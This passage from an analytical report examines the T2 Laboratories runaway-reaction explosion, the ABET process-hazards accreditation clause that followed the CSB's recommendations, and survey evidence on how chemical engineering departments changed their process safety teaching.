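| Recommendations | Test the reaction at higher temperatures; install a second water supply with its own valve and pump; lower the disk setting |

An engineer could find the causes from the piping. The consequences are harder to find, because the drawings don't show that diglyme reacts with sodium. A team that knew only about the intended reaction might have written "batch overheats, poor yield" and moved on to the next line.

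The Chemical Safety Board thought that a thorough HAZOP would probably have exposed the need for more testing. But not every hazard assessment is thorough. In an earlier case the Board investigated, Morton International had assessed the hazards of a dye process twice before the reactor exploded in New Jersey in 1998, and neither assessment considered a runaway reaction. A HAZOP helps people apply what they know about a process, so it is much less help to a team that has never heard of the hazard.

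### An illustrative LOPA

Once a team has identified the hazard, it can use LOPA to check whether the safeguards are good enough. In December 2007 T2 was making three batches a week, or about 150 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the cooling fails in one batch out of 1,000. That gives 150 × 0.001 = 0.15 cooling failures a year.

Suppose also that properly designed pressure relief fails one time in 100 and a connected backup water supply fails one time in ten. With both in place, the frequency of explosions falls to 0.15 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00015 a year. A company might set a target of 0.00001 a year for an accident that could kill several people. None of these probabilities comes from T2's records.

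| Working safeguards | Explosions per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 7 years |
| Backup water | 0.015 | 67 years |
| Backup water and pressure relief | 0.00015 | 6,700 years |
| Target | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |

Even with both safeguards, the plant would have 15 times as many explosions as the target allows. It would need another independent safeguard, far more reliable cooling, or a solvent that doesn't react with sodium.

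On these assumptions, the first row describes the plant T2 ran, because the backup water was not connected and the disk could not relieve a runaway. The true risk may have been higher, because the cooling system's drain valve had failed during operation at least once since 2006, and employees said T2 ran such parts until they broke.

The calculation also shows how an inexperienced analyst could go wrong. The worksheet from Willey and colleagues lists the rupture disk as the existing safeguard. A student who gives it the 1-in-100 credit calculates 0.0015 explosions a year and underestimates the risk a hundredfold. To avoid the mistake, the student has to know that the disk was set too high for this reaction.

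### What T2 did not know

In his last ten minutes, the chemical engineer warned a worker that he expected a fire, then went back to a room 50 feet from the reactor. This is the best evidence that he did not know the reactor could explode, since it is very hard to believe he would have gone back if he had known.

The plant manager was also a chemical engineer, and T2 had hired two more in 2006 to run the process. According to the Chemical Safety Board, none of the employees realized that a catastrophic explosion was possible. Both owners had worked in the chemical industry but never with reactive processes. The pressure relief was designed only for normal operation, which is consistent with no one having recognized the danger.

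Hall also told the meeting that T2 had spent money to protect itself against the hazards it knew about. This counts against the idea that the owners didn't care about safety.

The only other US producer, Afton, understood the chemistry. After speaking to the company, investigators found it "fully aware" of how the material behaved and knew of no accidents there. This suggests that knowledge matters, but it also weakens the case against universities, because Afton's engineers presumably came from much the same degree programs as T2's. Afton, formerly the Ethyl Corporation, had been making the additive since the late 1950s and could teach its engineers on the job, while nobody at T2 had the experience to do that.

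The Chemical Safety Board reasoned similarly. When one of its members asked Hall why the investigators had concentrated on education, he answered that they had seen several small, entrepreneurial companies take up dangerous chemistry without recognising the hazard. Federal process safety rules did not cover T2's process, although some employees had thought they might and had planned to adopt some of the required measures. The board had already made recommendations to regulators, industry bodies and large companies, and was looking for a way to reach small ones. Every small chemical company needs somebody who understands chemistry, and that person has usually been to university.

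That is a sensible reason to try education, but it doesn't show that poor education caused the explosion. The board also cited a 2006 survey in which few departments required process safety. If most chemical engineers hadn't studied the subject, the owner's lack of training was common and can't by itself explain why T2 exploded when most plants did not.

### The warnings T2 had

While T2 was scaling up the process, one of its design consultants told the company that it needed a HAZOP. The investigators found no evidence that T2 ever did one. The owners may not have understood why it mattered, but they must have known that such a study existed.

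There were also warning signs in the early batches. Batch 1, in January 2004, produced unexpected heat in the first step, so T2 added cooling there. Batch 5 ran away, and Batch 10 also became hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe after each of the first ten batches, so it never repeated a batch to find out what had gone wrong. After Batch 11, it told its investors that the plant had started up successfully.

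"They normalized that deviation," Hall told the meeting, meaning that each time T2 regained control of an overheating batch, the recovery seemed to confirm that overheating was manageable. He compared this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched after seals had failed on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle. The comparison weakens the argument that better education would have prevented the T2 accident, since NASA had many well-educated engineers.

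T2 was also short of money, so it bought a second-hand reactor. After its investors left in 2004, it relied on sales to pay for raw materials. The board spent about $125,000 on its tests, which would have been a serious expense for a company with a dozen employees. Only about six US laboratories offered such testing commercially, so T2 might also have faced a delay. T2 could probably have spent less than the board, because the board had hired some of the country's leading specialists and even its first, smaller-scale tests had revealed the second reaction. Once T2 knew about that reaction, a lower disk setting would probably have cost little compared with the reactor.

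The missing emergency instructions are harder to blame on cost or chemistry. Under earlier operating procedures, operators were to fully open the water supply and a manual bypass if cooling failed. The procedures in use on the day of the accident had no instructions for a loss of cooling.

T2 increased its batch quantities by a third, and investigators found no record that it had analysed the risk first. But the fire had destroyed the company's documents on later batches, so the missing record doesn't prove that T2 skipped the analysis.

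Other runaway accidents have had a similar mix of causes. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* lists management deficiencies as well as poor understanding of the chemistry, inadequate cooling, and inadequate safety systems and procedures, all of which were present at T2.

### What better teaching could have changed

To prevent the explosion, a better-taught engineer would have had to suspect a runaway reaction, pay for the right test, and change the plant based on the result.

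Teaching could have helped most with the first of these. The engineer needed to ask what else might react if the batch became too hot, and to know that laboratories could test for it. He could have done this without already knowing that sodium reacts with diglyme. SAChE's present two-and-a-half-hour course on chemical reactivity tries to teach about this much. An engineer who had studied runaway reactions would also have had good reason to treat the overheating in Batch 5 as a near miss, whereas T2 treated it as a problem with the recipe.

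Free guidance was available to anyone who knew to look for it. HSE wrote its leaflet for small and medium-sized companies, and CCPS had published a book on managing reactive hazards that people could read online.

It is much less certain whether he would then have acted. He would have had to stop or delay production at a company that needed the sales. As a co-owner, he had more power to do this than most engineers, but also more to lose. Better teaching would probably have made the accident less likely, mainly because the most effective change was simple once somebody understood the reaction. However, the evidence does not show that better teaching would have prevented the accident.

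The same owner was active on his university's advisory board for the chemical engineering curriculum. Departments rely on such people to tell them what industry needs. He could have asked for more teaching on reactive hazards, but he was unlikely to notice that the curriculum lacked it when his own knowledge had the same gap.

At least two other people could also have caught the problem. The other owner, a chemist, ran the laboratory tests that stopped at 380°F. The president of the company that distributed the additive supplied the patents and supported the research, and had a doctorate in chemistry and more than 20 years' experience. A process safety requirement for chemical engineering degrees would not have changed the training of either.

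## What does the ABET requirement demand, and how is it enforced?

ABET requires chemical engineering degrees to cover process hazards, but it does not specify which hazards or how many hours, and it does not require a separate course or a test of graduates. A volunteer evaluator judges whether the department has done enough.

### Seven words about hazards

In its 2009 report on the T2 explosion, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) made three recommendations. In the first two, it asked AIChE and ABET to work together "to add reactive hazard awareness" to the requirements for bachelor's degrees in chemical engineering. The third was to promote SAChE's certificates. At the time, accredited degrees did not have to include any process safety.

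AIChE had proposed changes by November 2010, according to Gunaratnam's *CSB Recommendations From the T2 Laboratories Inc. Investigation* (2010). The wording was still going through ABET's approval process when AIChE announced the talk *Process Hazards Emphasis In the New ABET Chemical Engineering Program Criteria* (2011) for its October 2011 meeting. ABET approved the wording in October 2011, about two years after the CSB's report, and evaluators first applied it in the 2012–13 reviews. Harding and colleagues date the new rule to 2010, which must be too early if ABET was still considering it in 2011.

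The requirement comes at the end of a longer sentence. In the early version that Harding and colleagues quote, the curriculum had to include the use of science to design, analyse and control chemical, physical or biological processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes". That last phrase was the response to the CSB. In the criteria for 2026–27, ABET has shortened the first part to "design, analysis, and control of processes" and rewritten the science requirements around it, but the wording on hazards is unchanged.

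This clause covers more than the CSB had asked for, because it includes toxic leaks, fires and dust explosions as well as runaway reactions. It is also less specific, because it does not mention reactive hazards. AIChE (2024) confirms in its guidance to evaluators and departments that the criterion does not specify which kinds of process hazard a degree must cover.

A department could therefore concentrate on fires and toxic releases, barely mention runaway reactions, and argue that it had complied. An evaluator might reasonably reply that "these processes" include reactions, so a degree that teaches reactor design has to cover the hazards of reactors. But the CSB had wanted a rule that required this unambiguously.

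### Coverage is not proficiency

In April 2012 the CSB's chairperson, Rafael Moure-Eraso, commended AIChE for exceeding the recommendation. The CSB closes a recommendation as exceeded when the action taken "meets and surpasses the objectives envisioned by the Board". The CSB (2012) described the change as requiring "proficiency" in all chemical process hazards "among a broad range of engineering disciplines".

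Both descriptions overstate the rule, because ABET's clause governs what a curriculum includes, not whether graduates are proficient. A student who badly answers the only exam question on hazards can still pass the course on the other questions and graduate, and the department has complied because its curriculum included hazards. The clause also applies only to degrees with "chemical", "biochemical", "biomolecular" or a similar word in the title, so it does not cover the mechanical engineers who design pressure vessels, or chemists like T2's other owner.

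AIChE could not easily have written proficiency into the clause. Under ABET's present rules, the criteria for a single discipline may cover only curricular topics and faculty qualifications. The student outcomes, which are the same for every engineering discipline, set out what graduates must be able to do. Departments must assess how far their students attain these seven outcomes, none of which mentions process hazards.

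The outcome closest to process safety is the ability to produce designs "with consideration of public health, safety, and welfare", along with several other factors. ABET's definition of engineering design also includes considering risks. But AIChE says students can consider risk in various ways, and gives risk to a project's profitability as one example. A department can therefore assess this outcome thoroughly without testing whether students can recognize a hazard such as a reactor losing its cooling.

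The CSB gave its commendation months before the first reviews under the new clause. That was fair to AIChE, since the board had asked for a change in the requirements and got one, but the commendation is not evidence that any department had changed its teaching.

### What AIChE could have specified

ABET could have written a more detailed hazards clause, since its criteria for some other disciplines specify how deeply students must learn a subject, how many settings they must work in, or what experience their teachers need.

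| What a rule can specify | In the hazards clause | In another ABET requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Nothing | Every engineering degree: at least 45 semester credit hours of engineering topics |
| Depth | Nothing | Architectural engineering: design level in one of four areas, application in a second, comprehension in the other two |
| Number of settings | Nothing | Civil engineering: experiments in at least two contexts |
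| Teachers' experience | Nothing | Construction engineering: at least one faculty member who has worked full-time in the industry and made decisions there |

The construction rule is the most interesting comparison, because SAChE's workshops are meant to address professors' lack of industrial experience. A similar rule for chemical engineering would require each department to have someone who has worked in a plant. An evaluator who doubts that anyone in a department can teach process safety can currently rely only on a general rule that the faculty must be competent to cover all areas of the curriculum.

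The levels in the architectural rule resemble the bands in Ford and colleagues' survey. AIChE could have set a minimum level in the same way, but it would have had to decide which level every graduate needed.

### What a department has to show

In its guidance, AIChE reads the clause as covering the "analysis and control" of hazards, and says that departments must state and justify their choices about how they teach them.

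The most demanding part of the requirement concerns design. ABET requires every engineering degree to end with a major design project, and chemical engineering students commonly design a whole plant. AIChE says students must consider process hazards as part of their process design experience. Every student has to do this design work, so nobody should be able to avoid studying hazards through their choice of electives.

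AIChE also distinguishes process safety from laboratory safety, as departments often confuse the two. It calls laboratory training a necessary first step but says teaching on process hazards should go further. A department does not need a separate process safety course, but it must identify the courses that cover the subject.

Besides the self-study report and the interviews, the evaluator has transcripts and coursework. The transcripts come from a sample of students who graduated in the past year, and the evaluator's list includes "Process hazards, particularly in process design". The coursework includes syllabuses, homework, exams and graded design reports, which show what teachers asked of students and how well the students did it.

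For the transcript check, AIChE says that an evaluator can decide from course titles and catalogue descriptions whether a degree meets the curriculum requirements. But a title is poor evidence, because a course called "Process Design and Safety" might spend only an hour on safety. A graded design report is much better evidence than a title or a syllabus, because it would show if students had proposed storing a large quantity of a toxic intermediate and the professor had not commented on it.

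One department might require every student to take a 40-hour process safety course and then carry out a HAZOP on the plant they have designed. Another might give three lectures on hazards in its design course and have students write a page about them in the final report. Both departments can name a course that covers the subject, include hazards in the design project, and go beyond laboratory safety. An evaluator might doubt that three lectures are enough, but would struggle to name a rule that the second department had broken.

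AIChE also bars evaluators from requiring a separate course or coverage of a particular hazard. The design project must use "appropriate engineering standards", and AIChE's examples include process hazard analysis and pressure relief. Evaluators may check that the standards are appropriate, but may not prescribe which ones students use. Students in one department might therefore apply standards for pressure relief while those in another apply standards for choosing construction materials.

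AIChE's guidance is far more specific about the department's own laboratories. It suggests that evaluators check whether gas cylinders are secure, whether fire extinguisher inspections are up to date, and whether anyone has put flammable materials in an ordinary commercial refrigerator. ABET will cite uncorrected safety violations under its policy manual, separately from the hazards clause. Evaluators have no such checklist for process safety teaching, partly because the quality of teaching takes longer to judge than whether a gas cylinder is secure.

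In a survey after each visit, AIChE asks the evaluator how the curriculum included the control of process hazards. If the answer mentions laboratory training, AIChE also asks how that training relates to process hazards. AIChE probably includes this follow-up because some departments or evaluators still treat laboratory safety as a way of meeting the clause, more than a decade after it took effect.

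### What happens when a department falls short

ABET sorts shortcomings into three grades. Cleveland State University's *Bachelor of Chemical Engineering 2007-2008 Assessment* reproduces some of the definitions ABET used at the time. The examples in the table are hypothetical and show how the grades might apply to the hazards clause.

| Grade | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The degree does not satisfy the criterion | No required course covers process hazards |
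| Weakness | Compliance is not strong enough, and the department must act before the next evaluation | Hazards appear in one lecture but hardly at all in the design project |
| Concern | The degree satisfies the criterion now but might not in future | The only professor who teaches hazards is about to retire |

An evaluator can also make an observation, which is a suggestion with no direct bearing on accreditation.

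A deficiency has the most serious consequences for a new degree. According to AIChE, ABET will not accredit the degree until the department has corrected the deficiency for all current and future students and at least one student has graduated from the corrected program. ABET can accredit a new degree with a lesser shortcoming, but may require a report or another visit before the next full review.

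Departments can also respond between the visit and ABET's decision the following July. A department that had neglected to teach hazards could add them to its design course in those months and might avoid any lasting penalty. The rule would then have improved the course, but the public record would show only that the degree was accredited.

AIChE acknowledges that teams visiting the same department a few years apart sometimes reach different conclusions, such as whether a course counts as engineering or basic science. The clause on hazards is so short that it probably leaves more room for disagreement than the classification of a course. AIChE tries to limit the variation by giving each evaluator a liaison from its accreditation committee who can advise on chemical engineering questions.

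There appear to be no public figures on how often evaluators cite departments under the hazards clause, and ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual* (2026) makes them very hard for an outsider to compile. Universities may not publicly quote ABET's confidential correspondence about reviews. With few exceptions, they also may not publish or imply the length of the accreditation period ABET has granted. A short period could reveal that the evaluators had found a problem.

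AIChE's 2024 guidance lists eight issues that departments frequently encounter, ranging from poorly reviewed educational objectives to the need to back up files. None concerns process hazards. Perhaps departments meet the hazards requirement easily, or perhaps evaluators accept very little as meeting it. AIChE could find out, since its committee reviews the shortcomings of chemical engineering degrees every year. It could publish an annual count of the shortcomings that involve the hazards clause, without naming any department.

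### The revision of 2025–26

ABET's engineering delegates were due to settle the final text of the October 2025 draft in autumn 2026. No decision appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether they adopted the draft.

The draft would make three main changes:

- It lists the core subjects of the degree: material and energy balances, thermodynamics, fluid mechanics, heat and mass transfer, reaction or reactor engineering, process control, and separations.
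- The hazards clause would apply to these engineering subjects as well as to the basic sciences, though its seven words on hazards stay the same.
- Professors who teach courses specific to the degree must have had training in effective teaching within the past six years.

Under AIChE's 2024 guidance, a degree must cover both process safety and process control (keeping temperature, pressure and flow where they should be), but neither needs its own course. The draft would end this equal treatment by adding process control to the list of core subjects, while process safety would remain part of a clause about applying those subjects.

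One argument for leaving it there is that hazards arise in reactors, pipes and distillation columns, so a professor can teach them in the courses on those subjects, as Louvar wanted SAChE's material to be used. The draft could even strengthen the case for teaching reactive hazards, because a department that has to teach reactor engineering and the hazards of applying it would find it harder to justify leaving out runaway reactions.

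The teaching requirement is of limited use for process safety because it concerns how professors teach. A professor could meet it with a workshop on running group discussions. A SAChE workshop might also count if it dealt with teaching methods. The draft does not require professors to have worked in industry or to know any process safety.

### Britain names what graduates must do

IChemE, the British-based counterpart of AIChE, accredits chemical engineering degrees in several countries. Its process safety learning outcome, A2.6, names six things that graduates must know or be able to do, including applying HAZOP. An IChemE evaluator can therefore ask to see students' HAZOP work, which is a more specific check than an American evaluator's question of whether the curriculum covers hazards.

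The IChemE Safety Centre, a separate part of the institution, has published a longer list as guidance. The Centre asked companies what they expected graduates to know and then consulted universities, according to *Improve Process Safety in Undergraduate Education* (Gyenes, 2019). The list has eleven outcomes for classroom teaching and a section on laboratory work, design projects and industrial placements.

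The first three classroom outcomes deal with basic ideas, including the difference between process safety and personal safety. Three more concern design. Students should be able to list ways of making a process inherently safer, describe the benefits of several barriers against an accident, and compare code-based design with risk-based design. The remaining five cover risk assessment, including the principle in British law that companies must reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and how inspection and maintenance keep barriers effective.

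Most of the eleven outcomes require students to define, describe, list or compare. The clearest exception includes performing a hazard identification or risk assessment on a case study. Although the list is detailed, a student could meet most of the outcomes by remembering lectures, much as students can pass SAChE's reactivity course.

AIChE had something similar available when it drafted the ABET clause. In February 2010, SAChE published eight recommendations on what graduates should know, which Harding and colleagues describe as guidance for meeting the ABET requirement. They include inherently safer design, the main safety regulations, and "Proficiency with at least one hazard identification procedure". The hazard identification recommendation is much closer than the clause to what the CSB believed it had obtained, but departments do not have to follow it.

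| Document | Must departments follow it? | Content | Practical hazard study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABET's hazards clause | Yes, to be accredited by ABET | Hazards of processes, unspecified | Not required |
| SAChE's recommendations | No | Eight topics | Proficiency in at least one method |
| IChemE's outcome A2.6 | Yes, to be accredited by IChemE | Six things to know or do | Students must be able to apply HAZOP |
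| IChemE Safety Centre's list | No | Eleven classroom outcomes and a section on practice | A case study |

The Safety Centre asked eight universities to compare its list with their own teaching. All eight taught process safety and were supporting members of the Centre, so they were not typical. Even so, their answers on risk assessment varied widely. At one, students used industry software to calculate the risks of real plants. Another described a three-hour course on risk management. Some universities said they had too little time for the subject.

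These answers show a limit of detailed rules. Both universities could say that they taught risk assessment, although their students had probably learned very different amounts. A rule would need to specify the work students must do, as well as the topic, to distinguish between them. IChemE is still considering the question. In *Assuring competence in process safety for chemical engineers*, Conlin and Nicholls (2024) recommended embedding the Safety Centre's outcomes in undergraduate teaching.

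### A short clause or a detailed one?

The main argument for a short clause is that departments differ. One may send most of its graduates to oil refineries and another to vaccine factories, which have different serious hazards. The present clause lets each department teach what its students will need. A detailed list would also take up teaching time in a crowded degree, and every specialist would have a reason to want another item added.

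A list can also encourage superficial teaching. A department that has to cover eight topics might give each one a lecture, record the dates for the evaluator, and stop there. A long checklist would also make it harder for AIChE's accreditation committee to follow its instructions to avoid "strict, narrow interpretations" and to help departments improve "without undue effort".

The short wording of the hazards clause has also lasted. ABET has rewritten the criteria around it since 2011 without needing to change its seven words. A list of methods would have needed more updating, and each substantive change would have required a round of approvals and public comment.

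The argument for a more detailed rule is that it would set a minimum evaluators could check. If the rule named reactive hazards, an evaluator could ask where the department taught them, and leaving them out would be a clear failure rather than a matter of opinion. Employers would know the minimum every graduate had studied. A professor who wanted more time for process safety could also cite the rule when colleagues objected, which is difficult with a clause that three lectures might satisfy.

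The T2 case supports this side. The CSB wanted future engineers to recognise reactive hazards, and a department can arguably comply with the present rule without teaching them. AIChE might answer that a graduate who has learned to look for hazards in general will also think about runaway reactions. That may be true of a student who has practised looking for hazards, but it is less likely if the student has only heard lectures about fires and toxic gases, since nothing in a drawing of T2's plant showed that the solvent reacted with sodium.

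The argument for departmental freedom is a good objection to a long list of required topics, but a much weaker one to a single graded task in which every student carries out a hazard study on a process and looks up how its chemicals react. The refinery department and the vaccine department could each choose their own process. ABET already requires civil engineering students to conduct experiments, so a practical task should fit within its limits on program criteria.

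Such a rule would be easy to check, because evaluators already read graded design projects. It would require more of departments than the present clause does, since each would need someone who could tell a good hazard study from a bad one.

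## Did departments change what they teach?

About twice as many chemical engineering departments now report requiring a process safety course as in 2006, and teachers of some other courses report covering more hazards. The ABET rule probably contributed, but its effect is hard to measure because departments had other reasons to change and some started before the rule took effect.

### Counting required courses

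SAChE began in 1992, and there is almost no survey evidence on its early years. An AIChE committee surveyed chemical engineering teaching from 1965 to 1993 but asked very little about process safety, and AIChE did not resume the surveys until 2009. In the 1990 and 1991 surveys, some professors had already asked for more on safety in the textbooks for two standard courses.

The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M University made the first useful count in 2006, when it asked 180 US departments whether they had a process safety course. It repeated the survey in 2012. A third count, in *Hazards Associated with Chemical, Physical and/or Biological Processes in the ChE Curriculum* (Shaeiwitz and AbuBakr, 2014), used information from department chairs and ABET's program evaluators.

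Ford and colleagues ran the fullest survey, from February to May 2023. They announced it in newsletters and on a mailing list for department heads, and wrote to professors they knew. After removing duplicates, they had 96 usable replies from 95 institutions in the United States and Canada.

| Year | Departments that replied | Share requiring a process safety course | Number requiring one |
|---|---|---|---|
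| 2006 | 102 | 21% | about 21 |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% | about 29 |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% | about 30 |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% | about 42 |

Between 2012 and 2014, the share of responding departments that reported a required course rose by ten percentage points, but the number that did so rose by only about one. The share rose because the number of replies fell from 106 to 81. If 106 departments had replied again and the same 30 had reported a required course, the share would have been 28%. Some of the missing departments may also have had a course, so there could have been a real increase, but these figures don't establish one. Even with random samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

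The number of departments offering an elective course fell from about 24 to about seven over the same two years. The number of required courses rose by only one, so departments do not appear to have made their electives compulsory. Counting both kinds of course, the share of departments with any process safety course fell from 50% to at most 46%.

Other counts don't show a steady rise either. In a December 2011 poll, 17 of 87 departments (20%) taught process safety in a dedicated course, according to *Best Practices In Teaching Process Safety* (AbuBakr, Crowl and colleagues, 2012). *Assessing embedded process safety curriculum within core chemical engineering courses* cites a study published in 2016 in which the figure for required courses was 23%. Different departments answered each time, and the questions differed.

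The evidence for an increase between 2006 and 2023 is much stronger. The number of departments known to require a course doubled, although slightly fewer replied. If there had been no growth, at least 21 of the 78 departments that ignored the 2006 survey (27%, a higher rate than among those that answered) must have required a course, and none of the departments that ignored the 2023 survey could have had one. Both are unlikely, since a department that teaches a subject has more reason to answer questions about it. The main complication is that the 2023 count includes some Canadian departments and the 2006 count does not.

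By the same reasoning, 44% is probably too high an estimate for all departments. More than half of the respondents to the 2023 survey taught process safety themselves, and some replied because a colleague on the survey committee asked them to.

Surveys that ask a department about its own past avoid the problem of changing samples. In a 2023 survey described in *How We Teach Chemical Engineering Electives*, 26% of departments said they had turned an elective into a required course in the previous ten years. These courses were usually in process safety, programming or statistics, so some departments did this for process safety, but fewer than 26%.

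### Why the CSB gave a figure of 11%

In its report on T2, the CSB wrote that only 11% of departments required process safety in 2006 and that another 13% offered an elective. Ford and colleagues give 21% and 24% for the same survey.

The percentages differ because they use different denominators. About 21 departments reported a required course and about 24 an elective. These are 21% and 24% of the 102 departments that replied, but 11.7% and 13.3% of all 180 that the center had approached. The second pair matches the CSB's figures if the CSB dropped the decimals.

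The CSB's 11% is the lowest possible share, because dividing by all 180 departments in effect assumed that none of the 78 that didn't reply required a course. If all 78 had required one, the share would have been 55%. The true share was probably between 11% and the 21% found among those that replied, because departments with a course were more likely to answer.

The choice of denominator affects comparisons between years. The share with a required course roughly doubled on a like-for-like basis, but comparing the CSB's 11% with the 44% from 2023 makes it appear to have quadrupled. Harding and colleagues give both figures for 2012, when about 50% of the departments that replied, or 32% of all programs, had a required or elective course. Another 16% of those replying planned to create one.

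### Changes inside ordinary courses

A count of required courses misses departments that teach hazards as part of other subjects. AIChE's Education Division surveys a different part of the degree each year, and by 2022 it had returned to several of them. These surveys allow three comparisons over about a decade:

| Course | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics and reactor design | 2010: 25% covered reactivity hazards; 74% covered safety and runaway reactions | 2020: 68% covered reactivity hazards |
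| Material and energy balances | 2011: 64% covered safety, health and environment | 2021: 48% of first courses and 46% of second courses did so |
| Final-year design project | 2012: 64% covered flammability, the most common of 13 safety topics | 2022: 97% covered process safety |

The kinetics course, which teaches reaction rates and reactor design, is the most relevant to T2. Silverstein and Vigeant (2012) received replies from 60 of 158 programs for *Results of the 2010 Survey on Teaching Chemical Reaction Engineering*, so 25% is about 15 departments. They predicted that the coming change in ABET's criteria would probably make reactivity hazard analysis a major topic, either in this course or in a dedicated one. Ten years later, about two-thirds of kinetics courses covered reactivity hazards, which at first sight is a large change.

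The two surveys may not have measured the same thing. The 2010 results had a separate figure for runaway reactions, which 74% of departments covered. Ford and colleagues report only one figure on hazards for 2020. If the later questionnaire had a single item for all reaction hazards, a teacher who covered only runaways would have ticked it. The fair comparison might then be between 74% and 68%, which would show no growth.

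Ford, Brennan and colleagues (2021), in *How We Teach*, studied 87 kinetics courses at 80 institutions and found that more than 60% covered reaction hazards, but in less depth than the standard material on steady-state reactors. Only 19% of the projects set in these courses had a safety and health aspect.

The 74% figure also complicates the CSB's case for the rule. In 2009, the board reviewed a sample of curricula and called the teaching of reactivity hazards "limited at best". A year later, 74% of the kinetics teachers who replied said they covered safety and runaway reactions, the kind of accident that destroyed T2. Only 38% of programs replied, and those teachers may have been unusually conscientious. But many students before the rule may have heard of runaway reactions without learning how to check whether a particular set of chemicals could produce one.

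By contrast, reported safety coverage fell in material and energy balances, usually one of the first chemical engineering courses. For the 2021 survey, described in another *How We Teach* paper, Ford, Brennan and colleagues collected answers from 84 professors at 75 institutions. They reported first and second courses separately, whereas the 2011 figure combined each school's courses. The 48% figure is for first courses, so the share of schools covering safety in either course could be higher. The topic was also "safety, health and environment", which a teacher could cover by discussing pollution. The decline may be real, but the surveys show no sign of an increase in a course where Louvar's small doses would be easy to give.

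The two figures for the design project aren't comparable, because the 64% from 2012 is for flammability alone, and a department that skipped that topic might have covered toxic releases. The 97% suggests that by 2022 nearly every department included some process safety in the design project, where AIChE tells evaluators to look for it.

Teachers elsewhere in the degree have done less. In 2018, only 26% of programs used thermodynamics to discuss process safety, for example by having students calculate the pressure in a sealed vessel. In 2017, 46% of the main laboratory courses included identifying safety, health and environmental issues, but only 11.5% assessed it directly. In 2019, only 12% of programs had process safety content in the first year. However, increased coverage of process safety was the most common recent change to introductory courses, reported for 36% of them.

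Ford and colleagues compared these results with what departments told them in 2023 and found close agreement. They concluded that the amount of process safety in these courses had been stable over the periods they could compare, all shorter than eight years. If so, ordinary courses either changed mostly before the mid-2010s or have not changed.

### Did the rule cause the growth?

According to the Texas A&M figures, required courses were already spreading before evaluators applied the hazards clause in the 2012–13 reviews. About eight more departments reported a required course in 2012 than in 2006. Enforcement can't explain all of that growth, but departments could have been anticipating it. The CSB made its recommendation in September 2009. By March 2010 Daniel Crowl was giving a webinar, *Teaching Reactive Chemical Hazards to Chemical Engineers* (2010), to prepare departments that might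 not know how industry handled such hazards.

The December 2011 poll suggests that the growth started later. If only 20% of departments had a dedicated course two months after ABET approved the clause, the share had not grown since 2006, and all the growth came afterwards. The poll and the surveys differ too much to date the start to within a year or two, and timing is most of the available evidence.

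The clause's effect is hard to isolate because ABET applied it to every accredited chemical engineering program at once, which left no comparison group in the United States. In the same years, SAChE began offering certificates to students, the CSB's investigation made T2 well known, and from 2016 AIChE raised money for new courses and more workshops.

Canadian departments might have provided a useful comparison, because they generally seek accreditation from their own national body and ABET's clause does not bind them. If they had changed as much as American ones, the clause would look less important. But Ford and colleagues combined the two countries' answers in 2023, and the surveys of 2006 and 2012 covered only American programs, so there is no Canadian starting point for required courses. The kinetics surveys included Canadian departments in both 2010 and 2020. Someone with the original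 replies could compare the Canadian answers from those two years, although the 2010 respondents came from only three provinces and may be too few to show much.

ABET's review schedule offers another way to test the clause's effect. Programs have a full review at least every six years, so some were first reviewed under the new clause in 2012–13 and others several years later. If the clause drove the changes, departments with early reviews should have changed first. AIChE's accreditation committee could check whether they did. The comparison would understate the effect if departments acted long before their reviews, but it would be better evidence than any available now.

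Departments' own accounts show that both accreditation and industry mattered. In *Process safety in the classroom* (2015), Dee, Cox and Ogle studied published curricula and syllabuses and wrote that the clause "compelled" departments to adjust. In a 2014 conference version with the same title, they wrote that departments had immediately begun developing changes.

Northeastern University gave the most candid account in *Integrating Chemical Process Safety across the Curriculum*, which warned that losing accreditation would make the university less competitive and could cost it millions of dollars a year in tuition. The university revised its curriculum around the eight learning outcomes that SAChE had recommended. This is good evidence that the clause, or at least the fear of failing a review, changed what one department taught.

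Purdue University gave different reasons for its course. According to *Establishing a 3 Credit Course in PSM for Undergraduate Engineers* (2013), Purdue faculty and a team of alumni from industry created it in view of "academic direction and industrial needs". They had the idea in 2010 and made the course compulsory in less than two years. It had 45 lectures, and the final exam simulated an emergency based on a real accident. The timing is consistent with a response to the CSB, but alumni who had spent their careers in chemical plants had their own reasons to want such a course.

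A department that cared only about compliance would not have created a course like Purdue's, because a few lectures and a section of the design report would have taken far less work. The growth in required courses therefore probably owes a lot to professors and companies who already wanted them and used the clause to help persuade their departments. The clause probably had its most direct effect on departments that would otherwise have done nothing, and on the design project, which evaluators examine. There are no reliable figures for either effect.

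### One course, or some safety in every course?

Professors have argued for about 30 years over whether process safety should have its own course or be taught throughout the degree. In 2023, 46% of departments taught it only within other courses, 22% taught it only in a required course of its own, and 22% did both. The rest reported other combinations, which could include electives and extracurricular activities.

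Departments with a required course tend to be larger. The median graduating class was 73 in departments that both required a course and spread the subject across other courses, compared with 49 in departments that only spread it. As a result, 59% of the graduating students in these three groups had a required course, although fewer than half of all the departments had one. Larger departments may find it easier to spare a professor for an extra course.

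The case for spreading process safety across courses is partly educational, as in Louvar's theory of small doses. Harding and colleagues suggest that students could read safety data sheets in the chemistry laboratory, discuss major accidents in their first chemical engineering course, and compare the cost and risk of alternative designs in the final project. They admit that regulations are hard to fit in anywhere, and suggest teaching a regulation along with the accident that led to it. For example, the 1976 toxic release near Milan began with a runaway reaction, so it suits the kinetics course.

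The other, practical argument is that the degree often has almost no credit hours left for another course (Fogler and Hirshfield, 2021). The University of Michigan therefore developed safety modules, including the T2 exercise, for every core course.

Spreading safety across courses may leave nobody responsible for the result. One professor told Ford and colleagues that safety sometimes seems to be "added" to courses without being fully part of them. If the fluid mechanics teacher retires and the replacement drops the safety examples, the official syllabus may not change. A required course has a teacher, an exam and a fixed place in the timetable, so its disappearance would be much easier to notice. It also allows time for work that doesn't fit into part of a lecture, such as a full HAZOP.

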